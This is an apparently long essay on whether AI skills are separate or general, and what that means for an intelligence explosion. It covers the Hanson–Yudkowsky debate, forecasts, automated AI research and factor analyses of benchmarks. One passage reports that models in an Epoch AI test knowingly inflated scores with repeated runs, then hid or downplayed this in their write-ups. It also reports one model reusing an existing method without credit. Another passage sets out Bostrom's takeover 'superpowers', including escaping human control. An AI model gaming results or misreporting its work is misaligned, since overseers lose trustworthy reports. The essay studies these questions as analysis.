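Alexander has the better forecast. But Pinker's description would still be true of a system that improved at everything and remained better at some things than others, so the description should be judged separately from the forecast. Pinker's point about experiments also holds, because a machine that reasons a thousand times faster than a chemist may still have to wait for the reaction to finish.

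### AlphaGo Zero

The first major test of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate came in October 2017, when the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Its predecessor used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both, with no hand-designed features and no human games to learn from. After three days of playing against itself, it was better than any human.

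Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side ("foom" is his word for a sudden local explosion). He had understood Hanson to say that the need for accumulated knowledge would prevent rapid gains, and that no single laboratory could get far ahead without components from many other firms. But AlphaGo Zero was simple, came from one laboratory, and did better without any of the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without redesigning themselves.

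Hanson replied that computer science had long produced simple, general tools with superhuman performance at particular tasks. Computers sort lists faster than people, and linear regression, which fits a line to data, predicts better than people do from the same numbers. He accepted AlphaGo Zero as a good new tool of this kind. But developers solve most problems with complicated combinations of tools, and he saw no reason to think this was the last one they would need. He also noted that progress averaged over all fields had been slow, and repeated his estimate that human-level AI might take centuries.

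Hanson's reply is convincing about Go. The game has fixed rules and a definite winner, so a computer can generate as much practice as it needs. Few jobs are like that. When DeepMind later built a system for StarCraft II, a video game in which players can't see the whole map, it began by training the system on human games. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo wasn't a general AI. But if a simple tool for one game is weak evidence, Hanson's reply left open what strong evidence would look like. Readers who discussed the reply suggested a long series of systems that became more capable without becoming more complicated.

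In a later comment on Yudkowsky's post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said that GPT-2 and GPT-3 repeated the bitter lesson. A simple, standard architecture with a great deal of computing power beat many specialised programs without further training on those programs' tasks. Like other evidence for the bitter lesson, this counts against hand-built modules, but not against specialised parts that a single network forms during training.

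### How the debate's predictions have turned out

The two men said enough about the near future for some of their predictions to be tested against events.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Who was closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, Lenat's database of hand-written facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes, though he later had doubts | Almost no chance | Yudkowsky |
| Which would come first, AI or computer copies of human brains? | Brain copies, by a small margin | AI | Yudkowsky |
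| Could developers share what their systems learn and how they work? | Increasingly, as designs became standard | With great difficulty | Hanson, mostly |
| Did progress depend more on algorithms or on computing power? | Computing power and content | Algorithms | Hanson |
| Would AI need accumulated human knowledge? | A great deal | Much less, with the right architecture | Hanson for language models, Yudkowsky for Go |
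| Would progress come from a few large insights? | No, from many small ones | Yes, perhaps ten | Unclear |

Hanson's clearest failed prediction was about Cyc. He expected serious AI projects to import facts from its database, but today's leading models don't need them. Yudkowsky had objected that Cyc didn't understand the words in its database. He said one could test this by replacing every English name with a random string and seeing what the program could still do.

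Yudkowsky was most clearly wrong about computing power. He guessed that a mind of roughly human intelligence could run on a 2008 desktop computer, and perhaps on one from 1996. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that began the deep-learning boom in 2012, succeeded largely because its developers wrote it for graphics chips, which let them train a much larger network in about a week. Over the next eight years, the computing power behind leading systems doubled roughly every six months. Better algorithms also mattered, but this growth would have greatly surprised someone who believed Yudkowsky in 2008. In 2011, Hanson predicted that superintelligent machines would owe their abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources".

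The result on sharing is mixed. Most developers now use the same basic architecture, the transformer, so an improvement that one laboratory publishes can help many others, as Hanson expected. They can also train one model on another's output. But developers can't simply transfer what one company's language model has learned into another's, and they usually train a new model without using parts of their rivals' models. Methods and text have spread, but the market in ready-made mental modules that Hanson's picture suggests is much less developed.

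Overall, Hanson comes out slightly ahead if the question about computing power counts for more than the one about Cyc. But none of these questions is about what happens once AI does most AI research, and several answers depend on a generous reading of what each man meant. Yudkowsky later said that GPT-3 was simpler and more general than even he had argued, but it is hard to find a clear prediction of that kind in his side of the original debate.

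Hanson's prediction about timing has held up much worse. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. He thought the current boom looked like earlier ones and that AlphaGo was no larger a jump than others in the previous seventy years of computing. By October 2026, as Alexander notes, an internal OpenAI model just beyond GPT-6 had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Hanson preferred to track the share of US jobs that machines take over, which one mathematical proof hardly changes. Even so, his estimate of a century or more now looks far too long.

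The bundle view doesn't imply a long wait, but it probably contributed to the mistake. Hanson based his estimate on how much progress AI researchers reported in their own specialities, and assumed the same pace would continue. That method is reasonable if translation, vision and mathematics each advance through their own small discoveries, but it fails when one way of training starts to improve all of them.

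In a more practical recent remark, which appears in the newsletter *AI #170* (2026), Hanson compares language models to research assistants who sit beside a professor all day and do as they are told. He writes that they "can't be trusted on their own" but produce decent first drafts and useful feedback. His complaint is about reliability, and a system can be unreliable at many tasks without needing a separate module for each.

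## The view that skill at AI research can produce the other skills

An intelligence explosion could happen even with separate skills if one of them is the skill of building the others. A machine that was very good at AI research but bad at negotiation could design a method for training negotiation, apply it to itself, and become a good negotiator. Even if Hanson is right that a mind needs thousands of modules, he could be wrong about how long a single project would take to improve them, because the project's machines would do the improving.

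### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom develops this idea in *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, he thinks AI systems may have very different skills, and that an AI with a few narrow skills could use them to produce many others. He picks out six skills that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world and calls them superpowers.

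| Superpower | What the AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals in spite of opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning support and talking its way out of human control |
| Hacking | Stealing money and computing power, or escaping |
| Technology research | Building weapons, surveillance systems or spacecraft |
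| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on its other plans |

An AI has one of these superpowers only if it is substantially better at that kind of work than the rest of civilisation combined, not just better than any individual hacker or salesman.

Intelligence amplification differs from the other five superpowers on the list because it can produce them. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, researchers build a "seed AI" that gets better at improving itself until it does more of this work than they do. During the intelligence explosion that follows, it may develop whichever superpowers it lacked at the start, for example by using its skill at AI research to give itself social skills.

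Other superpowers can also lead to the rest. A persuasive AI could talk human researchers into improving it, and a rich one could hire them. One commenter on the guide imagines an AI that only trades shares but makes trillions of dollars, which its owners could spend on research into more general AI. Another replies that the world would close its stock markets before letting one trader become so dominant. An AI that relies on money or persuasion needs people to cooperate, and they may refuse or take years, while one that does its own research seems to need only computers.

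Bostrom distinguishes between having a skill and being able to get it. A mind's direct reach is what it can do as it is, while its indirect reach includes what it could do after building something else, such as a better mind. *Superintelligence 5*, the guide to an earlier chapter, applies these terms to three kinds of superintelligence: a mind like a human's that runs much faster, a large group of smaller minds working together, and a mind that thinks better and not just faster. These differ in direct reach. For example, someone working at ten times the normal speed could find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching side by side would be only a little quicker than one. Each kind could eventually build the others, though, so all three have the same indirect reach.

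Indirect reach includes any skill a mind could eventually acquire, regardless of how long that takes or what the mind needs along the way. A workshop with a lathe could build a printing press, but it would need iron and somebody who knows what makes a page readable. Two minds can have the same indirect reach even if one needs a week to acquire a skill and the other needs a century, most of it spent waiting for experiments to finish. Bostrom's distinction explains how one skill could lead to all the others, but it gives no reason to expect this to happen quickly.

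### From automated coding to everything else

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, does put dates on the process. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, has four milestones:

1. A superhuman coder does the coding work of AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster, and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies.
2. A superhuman AI researcher does the same for all the mental work of AI research.
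3. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better at AI research than the best human.
4. An artificial superintelligence is vastly better than the best humans at every mental task.

The first three milestones lie within AI research. The fourth also covers medicine, politics, business and everything else, so it depends on research skill producing the other skills. Reed points out in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that the scenario allows only about a year between the full automation of coding and the last milestone. He finds similar reasoning in *Situational Awareness* and in the view of Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within a decade.

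This view has some merit because developers train models for very different jobs with much the same methods, so a better method might help with all of them. Even if each skill needs its own training, preparing that training is engineering work, and AI could do it. Reed describes Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI models. The company says each environment takes one engineer a week to build and corrects one weakness in a leading model.

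Reed takes this as a sign that progress is piecemeal, and it does seem to fit the bundle view. But a thousand AI engineers working at the same speed would correct 52,000 weaknesses a year. If each skill needs only labour, having to work on each one separately is no longer much of an obstacle once AI can do the work.

### The objection from practice

Reed argues that most skills take practice, which labour in a data centre can't supply. He says practice requires real problems and real feedback, and that AI companies have neither for most kinds of work. He therefore expects superintelligence outside coding to arrive through the slow and expensive use of AI across the economy, though he still expects the world to look very different in 50 years.

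The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. An isolated AI could keep improving its test scores while its usefulness outside the laboratory hardly changed. This already happens in software, where feedback should be best. Reed reports that on SWE-bench, a test in which models fix faults in real programs, the programs' maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

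He also argues that the internet contains the wrong kind of data for most jobs. A model that learns to predict code is learning to program because code is a direct record of programming, whereas a politician's biography isn't a direct record of how to win an election. Reed compares the usual training of language models to training AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, on chess commentary instead of games. A model trained on advice about a board game learns to write advice that looks good, which is a different skill from finding winning moves.

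A relation from Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving AI, helps to locate the disagreement. In simplified form:

next version = improver(current version, feedback)

The improver is whatever mechanism proposes changes to a system, tests them and keeps the good ones. Better AI research means a better improver. But improvement also needs feedback, and Reed objects that without it even an excellent improver can't tell good changes from bad ones. Liu and colleagues add that feedback which differs from the real aim may steer improvement in the wrong direction. They also say that a system can get better at its tasks without getting better at producing the next improvement, which is a problem for the first three milestones as well as the fourth.

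### Can simulation replace practice?

One reply is that AI can generate its own practice. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, think developers may overcome a shortage of good data fairly smoothly if AI systems learn from their own actions, in simulations and in the real world. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. Liu and colleagues describe a more general system, Absolute Zero, which makes up reasoning tasks and checks them by running code.

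This works when a computer can tell a right answer from a wrong one, which it can do in much more than games. Genewein and colleagues' list of recent AI achievements includes a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations and draft repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. Reed treats coding as the obvious exception to his argument. Mathematics is another, and so is any engineering problem that physicists can already simulate accurately.

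For other skills, he has two arguments against simulation. The simpler one is that researchers can't tell whether a simulation is faithful unless they have access to the real thing. If a company's AI scores well on a test of running for president, only an election could confirm that the test measured the right skill.

Reed's more ambitious argument, which comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that some information doesn't exist until people act, because they reveal what they want through what they buy and do. A simulator can't look up how many people would pay for a new product, since they haven't decided yet. Reed compares this to playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that lasts about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, but the other players make it useless within five minutes.

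This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could work out a business or a war entirely in advance, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could become good at either. Strong Twilight Imperium players win by responding well to events they didn't predict. An AI might learn to do that by playing against thousands of simulated opponents, even though they would differ in detail from the real ones.

Hayek's point also doesn't apply to chemistry or drone design, where the answers don't depend on anyone's preferences. If existing theory isn't good enough for an accurate simulation, someone has to mix the chemicals or fly the drone. That takes time and equipment, but a company can plan and pay for it.

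### Faster learning and wide deployment

Another reply is that automated researchers will find better algorithms that let AI learn a job from far fewer recorded examples, say a thousand instead of a million. Reed answers that this doesn't help if no examples have been recorded, which he thinks is the case for most important tasks. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, getting AI to code as well as it does today would have taken tens of billions of hours of human work. He also doubts that algorithms have made learning much more efficient so far, and credits most of the gains to better data.

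But people also start new jobs without a million examples, and they learn by doing the work. So a better reply is that automated researchers could build an AI that learns on the job at least as fast as a person, and then deploy it. Reed doubts that these researchers could choose the right learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on, which evolution had.

This is the least convincing part of his essay. A laboratory can test a learning method on games, programs and scientific data that are new to the system. Natural selection never favored human ancestors for skill at tax law or particle physics, but their descendants can learn both.

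A fast learner with many copies would also have an advantage over any human apprentice. If a company placed a thousand copies in different firms for a month, they would gain more than 80 years of working experience, and the company could train the next version on all of it. This would shorten the time needed to learn skills in which each attempt takes hours or days, but it would help much less with skills that have slow feedback, because a thousand copies can't speed up a five-year clinical trial.

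Under this reply, the AI still has to leave the data centre, which Reed is happy to accept. He cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who has written of a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". In Reed's version, AI companies must persuade customers to share records of real work, so the holders of those records have more power than they realise. He thinks the companies may instead take over industries one by one and collect the data themselves.

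This would resemble Hanson's widespread acceleration more than a local explosion. But deployment can also produce a runaway leader, because the company with the best model may attract the most customers, receive the most data, and use it to improve the model further. Rivals and governments would see this happening, whereas they might miss an explosion inside a single company's data centre.

### Which parts of AI research AI can do

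Skill at AI research is itself a bundle of skills, including writing code, running experiments, choosing questions and judging results. At Anthropic, Favaro and Wright (2026) divided the work into 378 categories of task. If AI gets good at some of these long before others, that uneven progress is a problem for the research-first view within AI research itself, before the question of skills in the rest of the economy comes up.

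Coding is the part of AI research where AI is most advanced. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizons (the length of tasks they can complete, judged by how long the tasks take people), largely on software tasks. METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that these horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours, and on METR's coding and optimisation tasks they usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

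The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the exact horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons rose by 28 to 47 per cent when the analysis included people's failed attempts, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

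METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are closer to choosing a research question or judging a result than to writing a program, although Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

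OpenAI's internal figures give a more modest picture of everyday research. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

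But *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI found in November that its agents could complete, without human help, only 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Those tasks are roughly a tenth as long as METR's 27-hour time horizon, which is defined by a similar success rate. The agents completed 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of models after training. So their uneven results can't be explained simply by AI being good at code and bad at judgement.

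People still make the main decisions. OpenAI's staff set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes much the same division of labour across AI companies. Agents write and run code, repair research software and carry out experiments, and in some projects also propose and test their own ideas.

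### Can AI invent a training method?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that required all these skills together. Epoch asked two models to invent a new way of improving a language model after pretraining. It compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from a recent paper by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither had seen the paper. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time and no internet access, and had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide when to stop.

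Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced a technique that brought no improvement. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced one that achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment. But Sol's method also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15 per cent after Epoch AI adjusted for this and excluded gains made outside the rules. Sol seems to have achieved even that by copying existing methods.

Both models also made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A human researcher would therefore have to check everything, which would use up some of the time the AI saves.

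Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and they still fell short of it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging the source. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results. The models evidently had trouble carrying out a known idea too, so a shortage of original ideas can't be the whole explanation.

The test was hard and covered only one method. Epoch AI chose SDPO after human researchers had already succeeded with it, and most human researchers given the same computing time to find a new method would probably not have matched it either. The result is good evidence that these models couldn't replace the best researchers, but it doesn't show how they compare with ordinary ones. Owen and Bye also say progress has been exceptionally fast, with recent models scoring far better than models from a year earlier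 would have.

In other tests, too, AI was strong at engineering but weaker at research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye gave models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. The best models scored 65 per cent on average. Models had failed every task in an earlier trial by an Epoch researcher.

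Much of this unevenness fits Reed's argument, although he was writing about skills outside AI research. Newsroom America notes that developers have improved coding and mathematics by training on problems with automatically checkable answers, and that this is harder when success is vague or slow to confirm, as with the choice of a research direction. Tests can check a program within minutes, but it may take a year to find out that a research question was a bad one. Still, AI companies run thousands of experiments and can record the result of each, an advantage that an AI trying to learn politics would lack.

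### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. All the update's authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the author who expected it soonest gave it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also give AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

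Their main evidence is METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, which METR made after several months of work with unusual access to the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded the abilities of Anthropic's models were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further increase.

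Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from rival developers. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, but it warns that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A doubled pace can lead to such a short forecast if each year's worth of progress, measured at the old pace, takes half as long as the one before. The first takes six months, the next three months, the next six weeks, and so on, so any amount of further progress fits into twelve months.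 But a single observed doubling is weak evidence that the halving would continue. The calculation also leaves out the work that people still do, which could hold back the rest if AI can't take it over.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that forecasts of this kind don't match what happens inside AI companies. He compares forecasts with the companies' in-house data on the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Extrapolations from METR's chart give lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario gives lengths 111 and 114 times as long, respectively.

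The 33-fold gap between tests and real work might mean only a delay. If task lengths double every 3.6 months, real work would reach the same level about 18 months after the tests. But Naam also finds that task lengths in OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. If that continues, the gap will widen. The slower growth is a serious problem for the 2027 date, though it is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has doubled. Naam looks at how well agents do particular jobs, while METR looked at how fast a company's models are improving, which may explain some of the difference.

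The forecast about virtually all tasks needs more support than the forecast about AI researchers. Mowshowitz reports the doubling in terms of Epoch AI's capability index, which summarises performance on tests. A company could double its pace on that index without its AI learning more about how to run a hospital or win an election. Even if AI replaces the best AI researchers in 2027, it would have only months to master those other skills before 2028. It could plausibly do so only if simulation and very fast learning can replace most of the practice that Reed thinks those skills require.

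## Whether AI abilities rise and fall together

An AI that became an expert researcher would need much less practice at medicine or politics if those skills improved along with its research ability. Researchers can look for such links by giving many models many tests, and the same models mostly do well on all of them. Psychologists found this pattern in people more than a century ago, and Yudkowsky counted it as weak evidence for a central capability. The pattern is even stronger in AI models, but a central capability is only one of several possible causes.

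### What a factor is

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single hidden variable, general intelligence, accounts for the correlations between people's scores on different mental tests. Factor analysis is the statistical method for finding such variables. It starts from a table with a row for each person or model and a column for each test, and looks for a few hidden variables, called factors, that could reproduce the correlations between the columns. With one factor, the formula is:

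score = loading × factor + remainder

Scores are in standard deviations above or below the average. The remainder is the part of a score specific to that test, including luck. A test's loading is its correlation with the factor. If a mathematics test has a loading of 0.9 and a history test has a loading of 0.8, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 between them.

The square of a test's loading is the share of the variation in its scores that is associated with the factor, which is 81 per cent for the mathematics test and 64 per cent for the history test. "One factor explains 75 per cent of the variance" means that these squares average 0.75 across all the tests. If models' scores on a typical test have a standard deviation of 20 points, someone who knew each model's position on the factor could predict its score with a typical error of 10 points.

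The percentage describes differences between models. It doesn't mean that three quarters of any one model's ability comes from a general mechanism, and it can change a lot with the choice of models and tests.

Percentages from different studies aren't always comparable. Some researchers use principal component analysis, which is related to factor analysis but doesn't separate out the variance unique to each test. Others extract several factors and report what percentage of the common variance, the variance that the tests share, belongs to the largest factor.

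### From three factors to one

An early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors described the data best: comprehension (33 per cent of the variance), prediction of the next piece of text (31 per cent) and reasoning (17 per cent). The statistical fit was poor, which is unsurprising with barely more models than tasks.

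They found a correlation of only 0.22 between the prediction and reasoning factors, which bears on the idea that predicting text is the central capability. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at raw prediction. These models may have differed in other ways too, but the result suggests that one change to a model can improve one ability while weakening another.

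*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used far more data. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public repository and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates. On 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge, every pair of scores was positively correlated. The average correlation was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance. In people, the average correlation is about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50 per cent. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower factors beneath the general one but found only one narrower factor, which combined reading with specialist knowledge.

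Part of the difference from people comes from test length. Random error weakens correlations, and longer tests have less of it. Language models can take tests of a thousand questions without getting tired. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at their six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. They also had no tests of spatial ability, so their tests were more alike than those in a full human battery. But people's scores on verbal tests alone have an average correlation of only 0.55 to 0.60, so some of the difference is still unexplained.

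That doesn't make AI more general than human intelligence, because the models in the sample varied far more than healthy human brains do. They ranged from about 100 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, to more than 200 billion. A study that mixed people with chimpanzees and mice would probably find a very strong general factor too.

Two studies from 2026 confirm the pattern in newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor.

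*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed a July 2026 leaderboard that includes four benchmarks meant to imitate paid professional work. Only 96 entries had scores on all 12 benchmarks, and some were the same model at different reasoning settings. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and a standard statistical rule kept one factor. The four work benchmarks correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another, and didn't form a separate factor. Models that do well on exams therefore also tend to do well on simulated professional work.

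### Looking for a second dimension

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a weaker general dimension, which captured about half the variance in a more varied set of benchmarks. A second dimension was borderline statistically significant. Models that scored high on it were good at tasks such as operating a computer, but bad at understanding video and at very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

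Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for separate skills, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. But one company's models are a small sample, and the general dimension was still much larger.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) makes the bolder claim that models gain some skills at the expense of others. He analysed the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. After he removed the general component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative. The strongest of these, at −0.80, was between school arithmetic problems and graduate-level science questions.

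Much of this negative correlation comes from the method. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the general component, so removing that component is almost the same as subtracting each model's average score. The remaining scores must add up to about zero for every model, so a model that is above its average on one benchmark has to be below it on another. If five scores vary equally and must add up to zero, their average correlation is exactly −0.25. Krakauer's average was −0.24. Some pairs of benchmarks may still reflect real trade-offs, but the correlations would be negative on average even without any.

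Krakauer also found that the general component explained 92 per cent of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 77 per cent among models from the following six months. He attributes the drop to specialisation by developers. Each period had only seven models, so the drop could easily be chance, and his own tests didn't confirm a second dimension in either period.

Zhu looked for further dimensions by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven. With simple linear methods, three factors predicted the four work benchmarks better than a single factor did, by about 4 per cent of the variance in the scores. They also predicted the eight academic benchmarks better. With methods that use decision trees, the single factor did better. The scores probably have more than one dimension, but the dimensions beyond the first add little.

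### Why the counts differ

The number of factors a study finds depends partly on its rule for when to stop adding them. One common rule keeps a factor only if it is larger than the factors that appear by chance in random data of the same size. Chance factors shrink as the sample grows, so a large study can detect smaller real ones. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied this rule to 4,395 models and kept five factors, while Zhu applied it to 96 entries and kept one.

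The choice of tests also affects which factors can appear. A battery with a single programming test can't produce a programming factor, because a factor accounts for correlations between tests. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) splits broad abilities such as reasoning and language understanding into finer skills. According to Zhu, it found eight factors among 60 models, but it used 44 benchmarks and a different stopping rule.

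Capability indexes don't provide independent evidence on whether AI abilities rise and fall together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind Epoch AI's index, which places model ability and benchmark difficulty on one numerical scale. The method assumes that ability has a single dimension. That is a reasonable way to summarise models that differ mainly in overall ability, but Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is very capable in its own field.

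Most of these studies also leave out specialised systems. AlphaGo Zero, for example, can't answer history questions, so it can't be ranked on a leaderboard for language models. If researchers could include chess engines, route planners and translation programs, each scoring near zero outside its own task, the general factor would be much weaker. The studies therefore describe systems that developers designed to do many things, and they can't show that building such a system is the only way to make AI more capable.

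### How separate modules produce a general factor

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that a general factor can appear without any general ability. Suppose a mind has 1,000 independent modules, and people differ equally in the quality of each. Each test uses a random 400 modules, and a person's score is the sum of those modules' qualities. A given module has a 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 chance of being used in both of two tests, so the tests share about 160 modules. The scores correlate only because of these shared modules, which account for about 160 of the 400 units of variance in each score, so the correlation is about 160/400 = 0.4.

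Every pair of tests will have roughly this correlation, and a factor analysis will produce one factor that accounts for about 40 per cent of the variance. That is close to the figure for people, even though no module in this mind is more central than any other. To reach the average correlation of 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found in language models, each test would have to use about 730 of the 1,000 modules.

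Hanson made the same point in his 2014 reply to Bostrom on Overcoming Bias. He argued that most mental tasks use many modules, so a general factor would appear even if the modules varied independently. This is a good argument against inferring a central mechanism from IQ scores.

Thomson's model gives less support to the view that progress will be slow. If developers improve the 400 modules behind one test by 10 per cent, a second test improves by about 4 per cent, because 160 of its 400 modules are now better. That leaves 240 modules to improve for the second test. After five tests, the developers will have covered about 922 of the 1,000 modules, and a sixth test will require work on only about 31 more. So even without a single general ability, each new skill can take less work to improve than the last. How far this applies to AI depends on how much real skills overlap, and a skill unlike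 anything in the benchmarks might need modules that none of the tests use.

Krakauer mentions another account that does without a central ability. Mutualism, which the psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, holds that skills help one another grow. For example, a child who reads well learns more mathematics from textbooks, and mathematics helps the child to follow a science book. Suppose that each of two skills settles at a level equal to its own talent plus half the level of the other skill:

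reading = reading talent + ½ × mathematics

mathematics = mathematics talent + ½ × reading

Raising the reading talent by 3 points eventually raises reading by 4 points and mathematics by 2. Even if the two talents are unrelated and vary equally, the correlation between the resulting reading and mathematics skills is 0.8.

Mutualism supports the case for an intelligence explosion more than Thomson's model does, because it includes the kind of feedback that an explosion requires. Improving one skill improves another, and part of that gain feeds back into the first. The size of the effect depends on the fraction in the equations. If it were a tenth instead of a half, the same 3 points would raise mathematics by only 0.3.

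### When every score rises with time

A newer AI model usually has more computing power and data behind it than an older one, and its developers have trained it on more skills. It will therefore score higher on nearly everything, whether the gains come from one general ability or many separate skills. Human scores mostly avoid this problem because people who take an IQ test together are usually of similar age and don't gain brain capacity between tests.

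This effect alone could produce correlations as strong as those observed. Suppose two skills are unrelated among models from the same year, and scores on each have a standard deviation of 10 points. Suppose also that bigger budgets raise the average on both by 20 points a year. Pooling three years of models would then give a correlation of 0.73 between the skills. With a dozen such skills, one factor would account for 73 per cent of the variance. A rise of 20 points a year isn't extreme, since Krakauer found trends of 9 to 34 points a year on real benchmarks.

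Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own data, noting that models released years apart differ on almost any task. The problem also affects its comparison of 17 benchmarks, which found that the typical correlation between benchmarks of different kinds (0.68) is nearly as high as between benchmarks of the same kind (0.79).

Researchers have tried to remove the effect by estimating how much of each score can be predicted from a model's release date or size, then analysing only what remains. Kearns did this for size, using 19 sets of puzzles that test skills such as counting, logic and detecting sarcasm.

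| Study | What the researcher removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | Number of parameters | Average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | Release date | Average correlation | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share of all variance | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Release date | Largest factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |

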